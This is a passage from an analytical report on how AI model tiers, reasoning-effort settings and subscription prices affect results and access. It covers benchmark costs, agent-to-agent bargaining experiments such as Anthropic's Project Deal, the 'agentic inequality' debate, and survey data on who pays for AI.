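Long professional projects are an exception. AA-Briefcase tests models on multi-week projects with linked tasks and thousands of source files, and rates their work on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 1223 at low effort, 1470 at medium and 1720 at maximum. Moving from medium to maximum added about as much as moving from low to medium, although it took more computing. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the maximum-effort version would beat the medium one in about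 81% of comparisons. The maximum-effort version cost $17.79 a task, compared with $10.41 at high effort.

Effort also made a large difference on GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5's top effort level scored 407 Elo points above its bottom one and used about eight times the tokens. On the Elo scale used in chess, the top level would win about 91% of comparisons with the bottom one.

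### Stronger models can need less reasoning

A stronger model can cost less than a weaker one that needs to think for longer to get the same score. In the table, Fable 5.1 at high effort and Opus 5 at maximum both score 51, but Fable costs $3.91 a task and Opus $5.86. Fable's output tokens cost twice as much each, but it used about half as many. For someone satisfied with a score of 39, Opus at low effort is the better buy because it costs less than half as much as any Fable setting.

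Other Claude models show the same effect. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* notes that Fable 5 at lower effort often matched or beat earlier models at their highest effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that the mid-range Sonnet 5 at maximum effort would cost more per task than the stronger Opus 4.8 once a promotional price ended. So a subscriber whose plan leaves out the top model can use up much of their allowance on extra reasoning and still get a worse answer than the top model would give.

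A higher price doesn't guarantee a better model, especially when the models come from different companies. At maximum effort, Astra matched Fable 5.1's score but cost $3.26 a task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

Better training can also replace some extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues used test results from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how much of models' progress between April 2024 and November 2025 was associated with higher spending per test. The share was about half on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and much smaller on competition maths and software problems. They suggest that maths and software gained more from reinforcement learning, which improves a model during training without directly raising the cost of each answer.

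The software around a model can matter more than the effort setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test on unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. With ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. The whole test cost $38,166 at low effort but only $26,098 at maximum, probably because a model that has worked out the rules wastes fewer moves. When ARC Prize switched to software that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, scores rose to between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, including no reasoning effort, and the test cost less, at $17,332 to $23,457.

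### How light models compare with the best

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* compares Luna, the free ChatGPT model, with Astra, OpenAI's strongest. When both use maximum effort, Luna scores 52 and Astra 61 on an earlier version of the index. This 9-point gap may understate what free users miss, because ChatGPT's Think button may not run Luna at maximum effort. At low effort, Luna costs $0.01 a task and Astra costs $0.46.

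A few extra points can cost a lot more. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task in July at $0.21 for Luna at maximum effort, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5, which scored only one point higher than Sol. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 led V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by 12 points on strategy and operations work. Fable 5 cost $3.48 a task and V4 Pro cost $0.03.

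How far a light model trails a stronger one also depends on the company that makes it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 59.6% for Luna and 95.8% for GPT-6.2. Haiku 5.5, which free Claude users can select, scores 61.3%, compared with 93.8% for Fable 5.2. But Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which comes with a $4.99 plan, scores 92.5%, less than two points below Gemini 4 Carbon, the highest-scoring Google model listed. On the games in ARC-AGI-3, Haiku scores 2.8% and Fable 97.7%. The results table doesn't name the setup used for each model, so some of that difference may come from the surrounding software.

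The more expensive model isn't always better at professional work. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older and cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between them. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Finishing sooner keeps Astra's costs down but may have lowered its score.

Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, one of the largest gaps in Anthropic's comparison of the two models. Fable ran at high effort and Opus at its highest available setting, so a higher effort setting doesn't explain Fable's lead.

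The two models are much closer on AA-Briefcase. Fable met 66.1% of the marking criteria and Opus 61.2%, but Opus had the higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785, so it would be expected to win about 52% of comparisons with Fable. Presentation may explain why Opus rated higher despite meeting fewer criteria. When Artificial Analysis compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 on this test, Fable was ahead on correctness and analysis but behind on presentation. Anthropic sells both models and chose which results to publish, so its table is better evidence that the gap varies by task than of how large it is on average.

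The same table shows that a top model may not be worth its higher price for long. Opus 5.5 beat the more expensive Fable 5.1 on every measure except the AA-Briefcase marking criteria, where it was 0.3 points behind. ARC Prize's results are dated 22 September for Opus 5.5 and 9 November for Fable 5.2, so for about seven weeks Claude's $20 plan included a model that was better at most of these tasks than the one Anthropic reserved for $100 plans.

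### Which questions are worth the extra computing?

Long jobs benefit from small improvements at each step because those improvements multiply. In a test called GDP.pdf, models work from 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages. Experts wrote about 13 marking criteria per document, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra passed 33.2% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2% and Fable 5.1 26.2%. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria, it would meet them all 34% of the time. At 97% per criterion, that would rise to 67%. On a question with a single step, the same improvement would only raise the success rate from 92% to 97%.

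Routine advice has few steps, and light models already handle it well. In June, OpenAI said that its free default model at the time performed comparably to frontier models on its internal health evaluations (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI improves health responses for free ChatGPT users*). That was the company's own test, but the small difference between Luna and Sol in factual errors supports the same conclusion. Anthropic recommends Haiku for summarising, sorting requests and live customer support, and Opus for complex programming and office work.

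Neither more reasoning nor a stronger model reliably makes up for a missing fact. Fable 5.1 set a record on a test of factual knowledge by answering 67.2% of the questions correctly. But Artificial Analysis found that it gave a wrong answer to 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, instead of declining to answer, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5.

If the user can check the result, repeated attempts with a light model may be cheaper than one good attempt with a top model. The large job that costs $16 with Fable 5.2 costs $1 with Haiku 5.5 at its long-prompt price. Suppose Haiku succeeds 20% of the time and Fable 80%, with independent attempts and a perfect checker. A correct answer then takes an average of five Haiku attempts, costing $5, or 1.25 Fable attempts, costing $20. Without a checker, the user has to rely on one answer, and Fable's is four times as likely to be right. A lawyer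 might be able to read ten draft arguments and pick the sound one. A tenant who can't tell which is sound gains little from the extra drafts and has more need of a model that gets it right the first time.

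## Do people with stronger models get better results?

A stronger model can improve someone's results in two ways. It might help a tenant write a clearer letter to the landlord. This is an absolute gain, because the letter would be just as clear if every other tenant used the same model. It might also get the tenant a lower rent by bargaining with the landlord's model. This is a positional advantage, because it depends on the tenant having a better model than the landlord. If the landlord buys the same model, most of the advantage disappears, and both have paid for the upgrade. Someone on a free tier can lose money when the other side has a positional advantage, but isn't harmed by other people's absolute gains.

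### Working alone with a stronger model

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Translators with a model took an average of 414 seconds to translate a short text, compared with 601 seconds for those without one. Stronger models helped more. For every tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The slower half of the translators cut their time by 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

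In a second *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* paper, Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and did not find the earlier improvement in quality. Newer models still reduced task time by about 8% for each year between release dates. But on writing and analysis tasks, people with a model earned an average grade of about 4.35 out of 7 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without one.

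The models' own answers did get better. When Merali had them do the same tasks alone, the weaker ones scored roughly 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest 5 to 6 or more. People therefore improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. A grade of 5 doubled their $15 payment, so someone with one of the best models could probably have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged. Merali concludes that people can improve a draft only if it is at most slightly better than their own work, and that they bring better drafts down towards their own level. Some of the difference could also come from prompting, if participants told the models less about the task than Merali did.

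Participants used plain chatbots with few tools, on tasks that took less than an hour. The result may not apply to long freelance or office projects, where the strongest models have some of their largest leads over weaker models.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a similar narrowing on questions with right and wrong answers. Working alone, GPT-4o answered 71% correctly, people answered 55.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 39%. Access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points. Access to Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama scored lower than people did on their own. The 32-point gap between the models therefore shrank to 8 points between their users. Both models date from 2024, and the gap between today's free and paid models may be larger or smaller.

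In these experiments, a person decided how to use the model's output. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) also tested delegation. In it, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with the same model advising them in one game, coaching them in another and available to act for them in a third. In all three games, the model's proposals created more value for the group than people's own proposals did. But people who received advice often changed or ignored it, and traded much as they would have without help. Those who let the model act seemed to do better, though the evidence was only suggestive. If delegation stops people from changing or ignoring what the model proposes, differences between models should matter more when agents do the whole job.

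### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods that the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. AI agents did all the bargaining. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agent and gave each person a $100 budget. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without checking with the volunteers.

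Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The employees didn't know what distinguished the markets. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and swapped the goods.

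The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
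| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The mean price was $20.05, so Opus earned sellers about 13% of the price and saved buyers about 12%. The effect on the chance of a sale fell just short of statistical significance. Some individual differences were much larger than the average. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

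Almost all of the price advantage from a stronger model disappears when the other side upgrades too. If both sides of a deal move from Haiku to Opus, the seller's new agent raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, so the price ends up only $0.23 higher, and both people have paid for a better model. The two extra deals could be trades that would not otherwise have happened, or trades that Opus agents took from Haiku agents. The real market, where every agent was Opus, closed 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199, so there is no obvious sign that better agents increased trade overall.

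Participants didn't seem to notice who had the better agent. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 1 and 7 were unfair to opposite sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. An average near 4 doesn't rule out unfair deals, though, because ratings at opposite ends of the scale cancel out.

The survey also asked people to rank everything they had bought and sold in each market, which avoids this problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. But a group of 28 could be too small to reveal a modest preference for Opus, so the evidence that people don't notice a difference is weaker than the evidence on price. People also care about more than price. In the real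 market, for example, an Opus agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had.

If people can't tell that a cheap agent is costing them money, they have little reason to switch. Survey participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one set.

People's instructions to their agents mattered less than which model they had. Those who asked for aggressive bargaining sold items for about $6 more, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. After accounting for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect for sellers or buyers. An experiment by Imas and colleagues, summarised in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), found a larger role for the user. People wrote the prompts for agents that bargained for them, and the results varied more from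 person to person than when people bargained for themselves.

The stakes in Project Deal were low. At the real market's pace of about 5.4 deals per person, having Opus instead of Haiku would have been worth around $14 in better prices, before counting any extra deals. The volunteers all worked for Anthropic, which makes both models, and were trading used goods with colleagues. Anthropic also warns that its estimates of the price effects may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The effect could be larger in a market with companies on one side, since their agents would have more reason to press an advantage.

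### When a better agent creates more value

Stronger models also got better prices in simulated bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models trade electronics, vehicles and houses with each other. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and every dollar one side gained came from the other. Weak buyers paid a strong seller 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, and weak sellers accepted 7% to 14% less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on profit is larger. A seller who gets $90 instead of $100 for an item that cost $80 loses half the profit.

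In Project Deal, the buyer's and seller's models had nearly equal effects, but Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model mattered much more. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) also finds that one side's model mattered more. In the 1,049 games it analyses, one agent asked for something another agent held, and the holder's model decided the outcome. The choice of model therefore matters most for someone whose agent controls a budget or can approve a refund.

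Weak models also made errors that weren't entirely due to facing a better opponent. As a buyer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for the strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Overspending was most common when the buyer's budget was small. But GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, had the lowest rate of all, at 0.4%.

A fixed item can only change hands at a higher or lower price. Many contracts also have terms that affect how much value there is to share, and a better agent can improve these for both sides. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this with 9,840 negotiations between nine models. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Their combined profit is

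(60 × expected sales − payment) + (payment − 30 × quantity) = **60 × expected sales − 30 × quantity**.

The quantity determines the total profit, and the payment only divides it, because one side receives what the other pays. If the buyer were certain to sell 80 units, a contract for 80 would create $2,400 to share and a contract for 60 would create $1,800, whatever the payment.

Stronger models came closer to the best quantity. The weakest group captured 91.0% of the possible profit, the middle group 96.4% and the strongest 98.9%. The weakest group also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Nearly all of these contracts involved two models that don't reason before answering. Free ChatGPT users now get a small reasoning model, so such errors may already be uncommon for them.

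Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini from the same company. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit.

| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Each side gets a larger share by upgrading, whichever model the other side uses. A buyer gains 10.4 points by upgrading when the seller uses the small model, but only 2.7 points when the seller uses the large one. When both upgrade, total profit rises from about 94% of the maximum to about 98%, but the buyer's share falls. Out of every $100 that the best contract could produce, the buyer's profit falls from roughly $39 to $37, while the seller's rises from $55 to $61.

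Upgrading had less predictable effects across companies. A company's strongest model can still bargain poorly, at least when it sells. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. As sellers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept 43.3% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%.

When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, it reached agreement sooner, but neither the total profit nor the buyer's share changed significantly. Patience, which can be set for free in an agent's instructions, had a larger effect. The instructions stated how much each agent would lose from a delay, and patient agents, which would lose less, got much better terms. In the pairings of the two GPT models, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the buyer was the impatient side to about 67% when the seller was. A user who knows to tell an agent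 to be patient could gain more than one who pays for a better model. Across the main experiment, however, the design explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

### The "Agentic Inequality" argument

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that AI agents could create a new kind of inequality. They define it as differences in power and outcomes that arise because some people have no agents, or have worse or fewer agents than others.

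Sharp and colleagues see two differences between agents and earlier technologies, which also spread unevenly. An agent pursues a goal on its owner's behalf, so having many agents is more like employing a workforce than owning a better tool. Agents can also compete directly, so software could settle contests that used to depend on the people involved. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses, because companies have reason to sell agents in tiers.

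The experiments support the distinction between tools and delegates. Merali's consultants produced work of similar quality with weak and strong models when they did the final editing themselves. In Project Deal, where nobody could intervene, people with the stronger model got better prices. The tasks were too different for a clean comparison, but *Choose Your Agent* found the same effect of human intervention within a single experiment.

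The evidence on quality is more mixed. A stronger model from the same company usually won a larger share, but Qwen3-Max's results show that this doesn't hold for every expensive model. Sharp and colleagues allow for this by counting an agent's disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains, as part of its quality. That makes the argument more accurate but weakens its link to price, because a company doesn't have to charge more for a tougher negotiator.

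The claim that having more agents helps has the least support here, since none of these bargaining experiments gave one side more agents than the other. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which extra agents improved results on complex tasks, but helped less when the agents were very similar. Someone who can afford a thousand agents might find more deals by searching every listing in a city, but a test of one agent against another would not measure that advantage.

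Sharp and colleagues also suggest that a "good-enough tier" could cover most basic uses if the gains from better models level off. This works well for absolute gains, which don't depend on how good other people's models are. A tenant who needs a clear letter, for example, loses nothing if the landlord's is slightly clearer. It works less well in bargaining, where a better basic agent helps its users only if it narrows the gap with the other side's agents.

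### Is a weak agent better than none?

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, accept that people with weaker agents may lose out, but compare this with existing inequality. Wealthy people can pay lawyers, brokers and personal assistants to act for them, while most others manage on their own. An agent could compare prices, challenge an unfair charge or negotiate terms for someone who has never had a representative. Even a weak agent might leave them better off than having none.

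The experiments on individual work support this reply. Merali's consultants produced better work with a model than without one, but stronger models did not improve quality further. Weak bargaining agents are riskier because they can commit their owners to bad deals. A person who bargains badly might overpay, but would probably notice if the price exceeded their bank balance. The reply therefore depends on agents reliably staying within a budget and refusing contracts that lose money.

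A weak agent can also be better than no agent and still leave its user worse off than before agents existed. Suppose a tenant pays $1,500 a month in rent and has never bargained. The landlord gets a strong agent, which asks for $1,560. A weak agent gets this down to $1,530, and a strong one would have got it down to $1,510. The weak agent saves the tenant $30 a month, but the rent is still $30 higher than it was.

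The outcome would be different if the landlord had always used a professional negotiator and the $1,500 already reflected that person's skill. Replacing the negotiator with software might then barely change the opening price, and even a weak agent could get the tenant a rent below $1,500. Pattison and colleagues' reply is strongest where one side already had expert help, as often happens in lawsuits and in disputes between companies and customers. It is weakest where neither side used to bargain and only one can now afford a strong agent.

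## Who pays for AI, and how much of the gap in use comes from price?

In poor countries, price keeps most people from buying a paid plan. In the United States, price explains less of the gap in use, because most people who could easily afford $20 a month don't buy a plan, and people on the same plan use very different amounts of reasoning. The evidence doesn't show exactly what share of the gap comes from price, but some comparisons of people who face the same price show how much their use still differs.

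### Who pays in the United States

About 3% of Bank of America's household customers paid for AI services in early 2026, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). The median payer spent $20 in February, the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro. About 60% of paying households spent $20 or less, and 7% spent more than $100, or roughly one in 500 of all the bank's households. The 7% may leave out some people with a $100 plan, since they spend more than $100 only if sales tax or another purchase raises the bill.

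The number of paying households in February was 38% above its 2024 average, and the median payment was 10.4% higher than a year earlier. The bank identifies AI companies by merchant name, so it may miss subscriptions bought through an app store. It also excludes corporate cards.

In the first quarter of 2026, about 5% of cardholders earning at least $150,000 paid for an AI service, compared with 2.4% of those earning under $40,000, according to Consumer Edge, which analyses card spending. No income group in between exceeded about 3.7%. The gap between the top and bottom groups had grown from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in a year.

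But the share of people paying roughly doubled in both groups. The top income group's share rose by 2.5 points from about 2.5%, and its lead over the bottom group grew from 14 payers per thousand people to 26. The bottom group's share therefore started at about 1.1%. The relative gap didn't widen, because people in the top group were a little over twice as likely to pay in both years.

Even in the top group, about 95% of cardholders didn't pay for AI with their own cards. A $20-a-month plan costs 0.16% of a $150,000 income, so price probably doesn't stop most of them. Some have access through work, some find a free plan good enough, and many don't use AI much or at all. When Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults in March for Epoch AI, 49% had not used an AI service in the past week.

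Bank of America Institute found that Gen Z and younger millennial households were more likely to pay for AI than older millennials and Gen X, who usually earn more. Students often use AI without paying. At Middlebury, a selective US college, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that only 11.4% of students who used AI paid for any service.

### Which assistants people use at different incomes

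Income also affects which assistant people use. Epoch AI combined three surveys from March and April 2026 and compared each assistant's weekly users with all US adults.

| | Household income under $50,000 | Household income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 24% | 50% |
| Claude users | 6% | 80% |
| Microsoft Copilot users | 15% | 64% |
| ChatGPT users | 17% | 60% |
| Gemini users | 20% | 56% |
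| Meta AI users | 32% | 37% |

Half of adults live in households earning $100,000 or more, so dividing these shares gives the relative chances of use. An adult in one of those households was about one and a half times as likely to use ChatGPT in a given week as an adult in a poorer household (60 ÷ 40), and four times as likely to use Claude (80 ÷ 20). Only 201 people in the surveys used Claude, but the ratio is still about three at the low end of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval.

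These figures count everyone who used an assistant, including people on free plans. Claude and ChatGPT both have a free plan and a $20 plan, so their list prices don't explain why Claude's users are richer. One possible reason is that fewer people have heard of Claude. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 98.9% of respondents recognised ChatGPT and 77% to 79% recognised Claude. Meta AI reaches many people through apps they already have. Ipsos found that 55% of Meta AI's users had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger.

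A tenant who asks Meta AI about an eviction notice because the assistant is already in WhatsApp may never compare it with the free versions of Claude or ChatGPT. A lower price for Claude wouldn't help someone who has never considered using it.

### When an employer pays

Card data miss the many people who have paid plans through work or school. In the Ipsos survey, 5% of adults paid for Microsoft Copilot themselves, often as part of Microsoft 365, while 10% had it through an employer or school. For ChatGPT, 4% paid for it themselves and 3% got it through an employer or school. Both figures were 3% for Gemini and 1% for Claude.

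The smallest figures are unreliable. About 1% of respondents said that an employer or school paid for "Clarity AI", a service that doesn't exist. People also seem unsure which plan they have. A quarter of those with a ChatGPT subscription said it was Pro, which seems high given that only 7% of the bank's paying households spent more than $100.

People with employer-paid plans are the most likely to use AI for work. In Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), 38% of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own plan and 76% of those whose employer paid. Epoch AI suggests that employers may encourage use by providing a plan, but that heavy users may also ask their employers for one. If the second explanation is right, giving paid plans to everyone on a free plan would close less than the full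 38-point gap between free and employer-paid users.

The New York Fed's *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found that 15.9% of workers earning under $50,000 had used AI in their job in the past year, compared with 66.3% of those earning over $200,000. That is a fourfold gap, compared with a roughly twofold gap in who pays for AI in Consumer Edge's card data, though the two sources use different income bands. Price is unlikely to explain the fourfold gap, since anyone can use a free assistant. Some low-paid jobs, such as cleaning or driving, involve few tasks a chatbot can do.

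AI use at work also depends on the employer's permission. In the same survey, 37% of workers said their workplace didn't offer AI tools, and another 11% said their employer banned them. A worker in the first group might be able to use a personal account, but a cheaper subscription doesn't help someone whose employer forbids AI.

Employers also offer little AI training. About 38% of workers considered it important, but only 15.9% said their employer offered any. Workers without a degree were among those who valued training most, yet they used AI least and had the least access to training.

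### Different amounts of reasoning on the same plan

Comparing people on the same plan holds price constant. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) counts the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT Plus subscribers use. The subscriber at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median subscriber. For comparison, Claude's $100 plan allows five times as much use as its $20 plan.

Heavy users get almost three times as much reasoning per message. If OpenAI is describing the same people in both comparisons, they must also send about two and a half times as many messages. So part of the sevenfold gap comes from harder questions or higher thinking settings, and part from using ChatGPT more.

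The $20 price can't be the direct cause of this gap, because both subscribers pay it. But the comparison includes only people who decided to pay, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about people who can't afford Plus. It also leaves out anyone who moved up to Pro because Plus wasn't enough, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

It isn't clear how much of the sevenfold gap comes from skill or habit. A programmer and someone planning a holiday need different amounts of reasoning, and the second person may already be getting everything they need. Some subscribers who barely use ChatGPT may do their hard work in Claude or Gemini, where OpenAI can't see it.

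OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result. The report uses the gap to argue that countries should adopt AI more deeply, and it promotes OpenAI's programmes for governments. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, points out that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI and that the figures don't show that reasoning makes people or countries more productive. The token counts are still evidence that people on the same plan behave very differently from one another, but they don't show that the median subscriber is missing out.

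Use also varies widely when an employer pays. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that workers at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median employee. Among workers with an active ChatGPT Enterprise account, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis. Some of those who had never used data analysis may have no data to analyse, as Heise notes, but most office workers probably have questions that need reasoning at some point. Some who had never used reasoning may not know the option exists.

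The gap in use is also growing among companies with the same models. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) ranks business customers by the number of tokens ChatGPT and Codex generate per active user. In January, companies in the top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical companies, and by June they generated 8.3 times as many. Ranking companies by use guarantees some gap, but not that it will triple in five months. OpenAI attributes the growth to companies that now give whole tasks to agents, which generate far more text than a chatbot does.

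Money may still play a part. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise have more assets, more staff and larger research budgets than those without. A rich company can more easily pay for agents to run all day and for engineers to connect them to its data. Within companies, however, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than better-paid executives six months after their company adopted ChatGPT.

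### What changed when ChatGPT chose the reasoning

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to select it. GPT-5 automated that choice for each question. Days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

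The Plus figures are the stronger evidence of habit. These subscribers were already paying for reasoning models, but only 7% used one on a typical day. That share then more than tripled while the price stayed at $20. With automatic model choice, 7% of free users used reasoning each day, about the same share as Plus subscribers before the change.

Before the change, Plus subscribers were more than seven times as likely as free users to use reasoning on a given day. The change cut that ratio to about 3.4 but widened the difference from about 6 percentage points to 17. Price probably explains some of those 17 points, because Plus had higher limits. The rest comes from who subscribes, as people with harder questions are more likely to pay.

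Altman's figures don't come from an experiment. GPT-5 was a new model that many people were trying out that week, and some free users may have gained access to reasoning for the first time. The figures also count anyone who used reasoning even once in a day, so they don't show how much people used it or whether their answers improved.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI reversed the change for its cheapest plans, Free and Go, and stopped switching their users to reasoning automatically. If these users behaved as they had before August, few would have selected reasoning themselves.

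Free users now have the Think button. In OpenAI's screenshot, it opens a box headed "Get smarter answers", offering the free option and an upgrade to Plus. A tenant with an eviction notice can therefore get more reasoning without paying, but has to realise that the question needs it and choose the free option.

Free access doesn't guarantee that people will use AI either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers let randomly chosen students use AI for a learning task and gave them a ChatGPT account. Being chosen raised the share who used the account by 65.9 percentage points, so about a third of these students didn't use ChatGPT even though it was allowed and free. Students who rated themselves as more proficient with AI were more likely to use it.

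Experience can change how people use AI even if the price stays the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, people on individual plans sent 50% more messages a day than they did at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Some of them may have moved to a paid plan in that time, so the comparison doesn't fully hold price constant.

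### Where price does limit use

Price matters most to people who already use AI enough to reach a limit or consider upgrading. Among weekly users Ipsos surveyed in March, about 34% said they had to wait at least once a month before they could send more messages, and about 39% said they saw a prompt to upgrade at least monthly. But 57% said they had never been moved to a weaker or slower version, and another 25% weren't sure.

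On their busiest day of the week, 62% of users asked for only one or two quick tasks. A larger allowance wouldn't change much for them, although a stronger model might. Someone who asks one legal question a year never reaches a limit, but the free model may still give a worse answer than the one in a $100 plan. The survey measures how often people run into a restriction, so it can't show whether they get worse answers.

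Many people who already pay for AI say a higher price would change what they do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% increase, which would raise a $20 plan to $25. Thirty said they would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools.

More than half would therefore do something different, but those who switched to a competitor might get an equally good model. The 25 who would downgrade or stop, 36% of the group, are a better measure of how many would lose access to stronger reasoning. This was a small group answering a hypothetical question, and people often threaten to cancel subscriptions they then keep. The group's answers also can't show how many non-payers would subscribe if the price fell by 25%.

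### What a subscription costs in other countries

A plan at $20 a month costs $240 a year, and one at $200 a month costs $2,400. The table shows what share of a person's income each plan would take at three round-number incomes, chosen to represent a rich, a middle-income and a poor country. The incomes aren't the medians of particular countries, and the shares don't account for any regional discounts.

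| Annual income | $240 a year | $2,400 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (rich country) | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| $10,000 (middle-income country) | 2.4% | 24% |
| $2,000 (poor country) | 12% | 120% |

*Artificial Intelligence for the few*, a blog post, makes a similar comparison using national income per person. It borrows a UN target for broadband, which counts as affordable if it costs no more than 2% of average income. By that measure, a plan costing $20 a month is affordable where average income is at least $12,000 a year, and a $200 plan where it is at least $120,000. The post finds that no country's average income reaches the higher figure. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of the $200 plan costs more than the average annual income, so even the $20 plan takes more than a tenth of it.

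These averages probably make AI look more affordable than it is, because a few very high incomes pull them above what a typical person earns. The 2% limit is also somewhat arbitrary for AI. A freelance programmer in Lahore might be willing to spend 12% of their income on a tool that doubles it, while a tenant with one legal problem might not be able to spare $20. ChatGPT's cheaper Go plan costs $8 a month, or $96 a year, which is 4.8% of a $2,000 income, but it comes with the same model as the free plan.

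OpenAI's figures show that people in poorer countries can and do use advanced AI intensively, but they don't show that price is a minor barrier. Across more than 70 countries, many of them richer, Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the most reasoning per person. A high price relative to income can produce the same result, because it keeps lighter users from subscribing and so raises the average among those who do.

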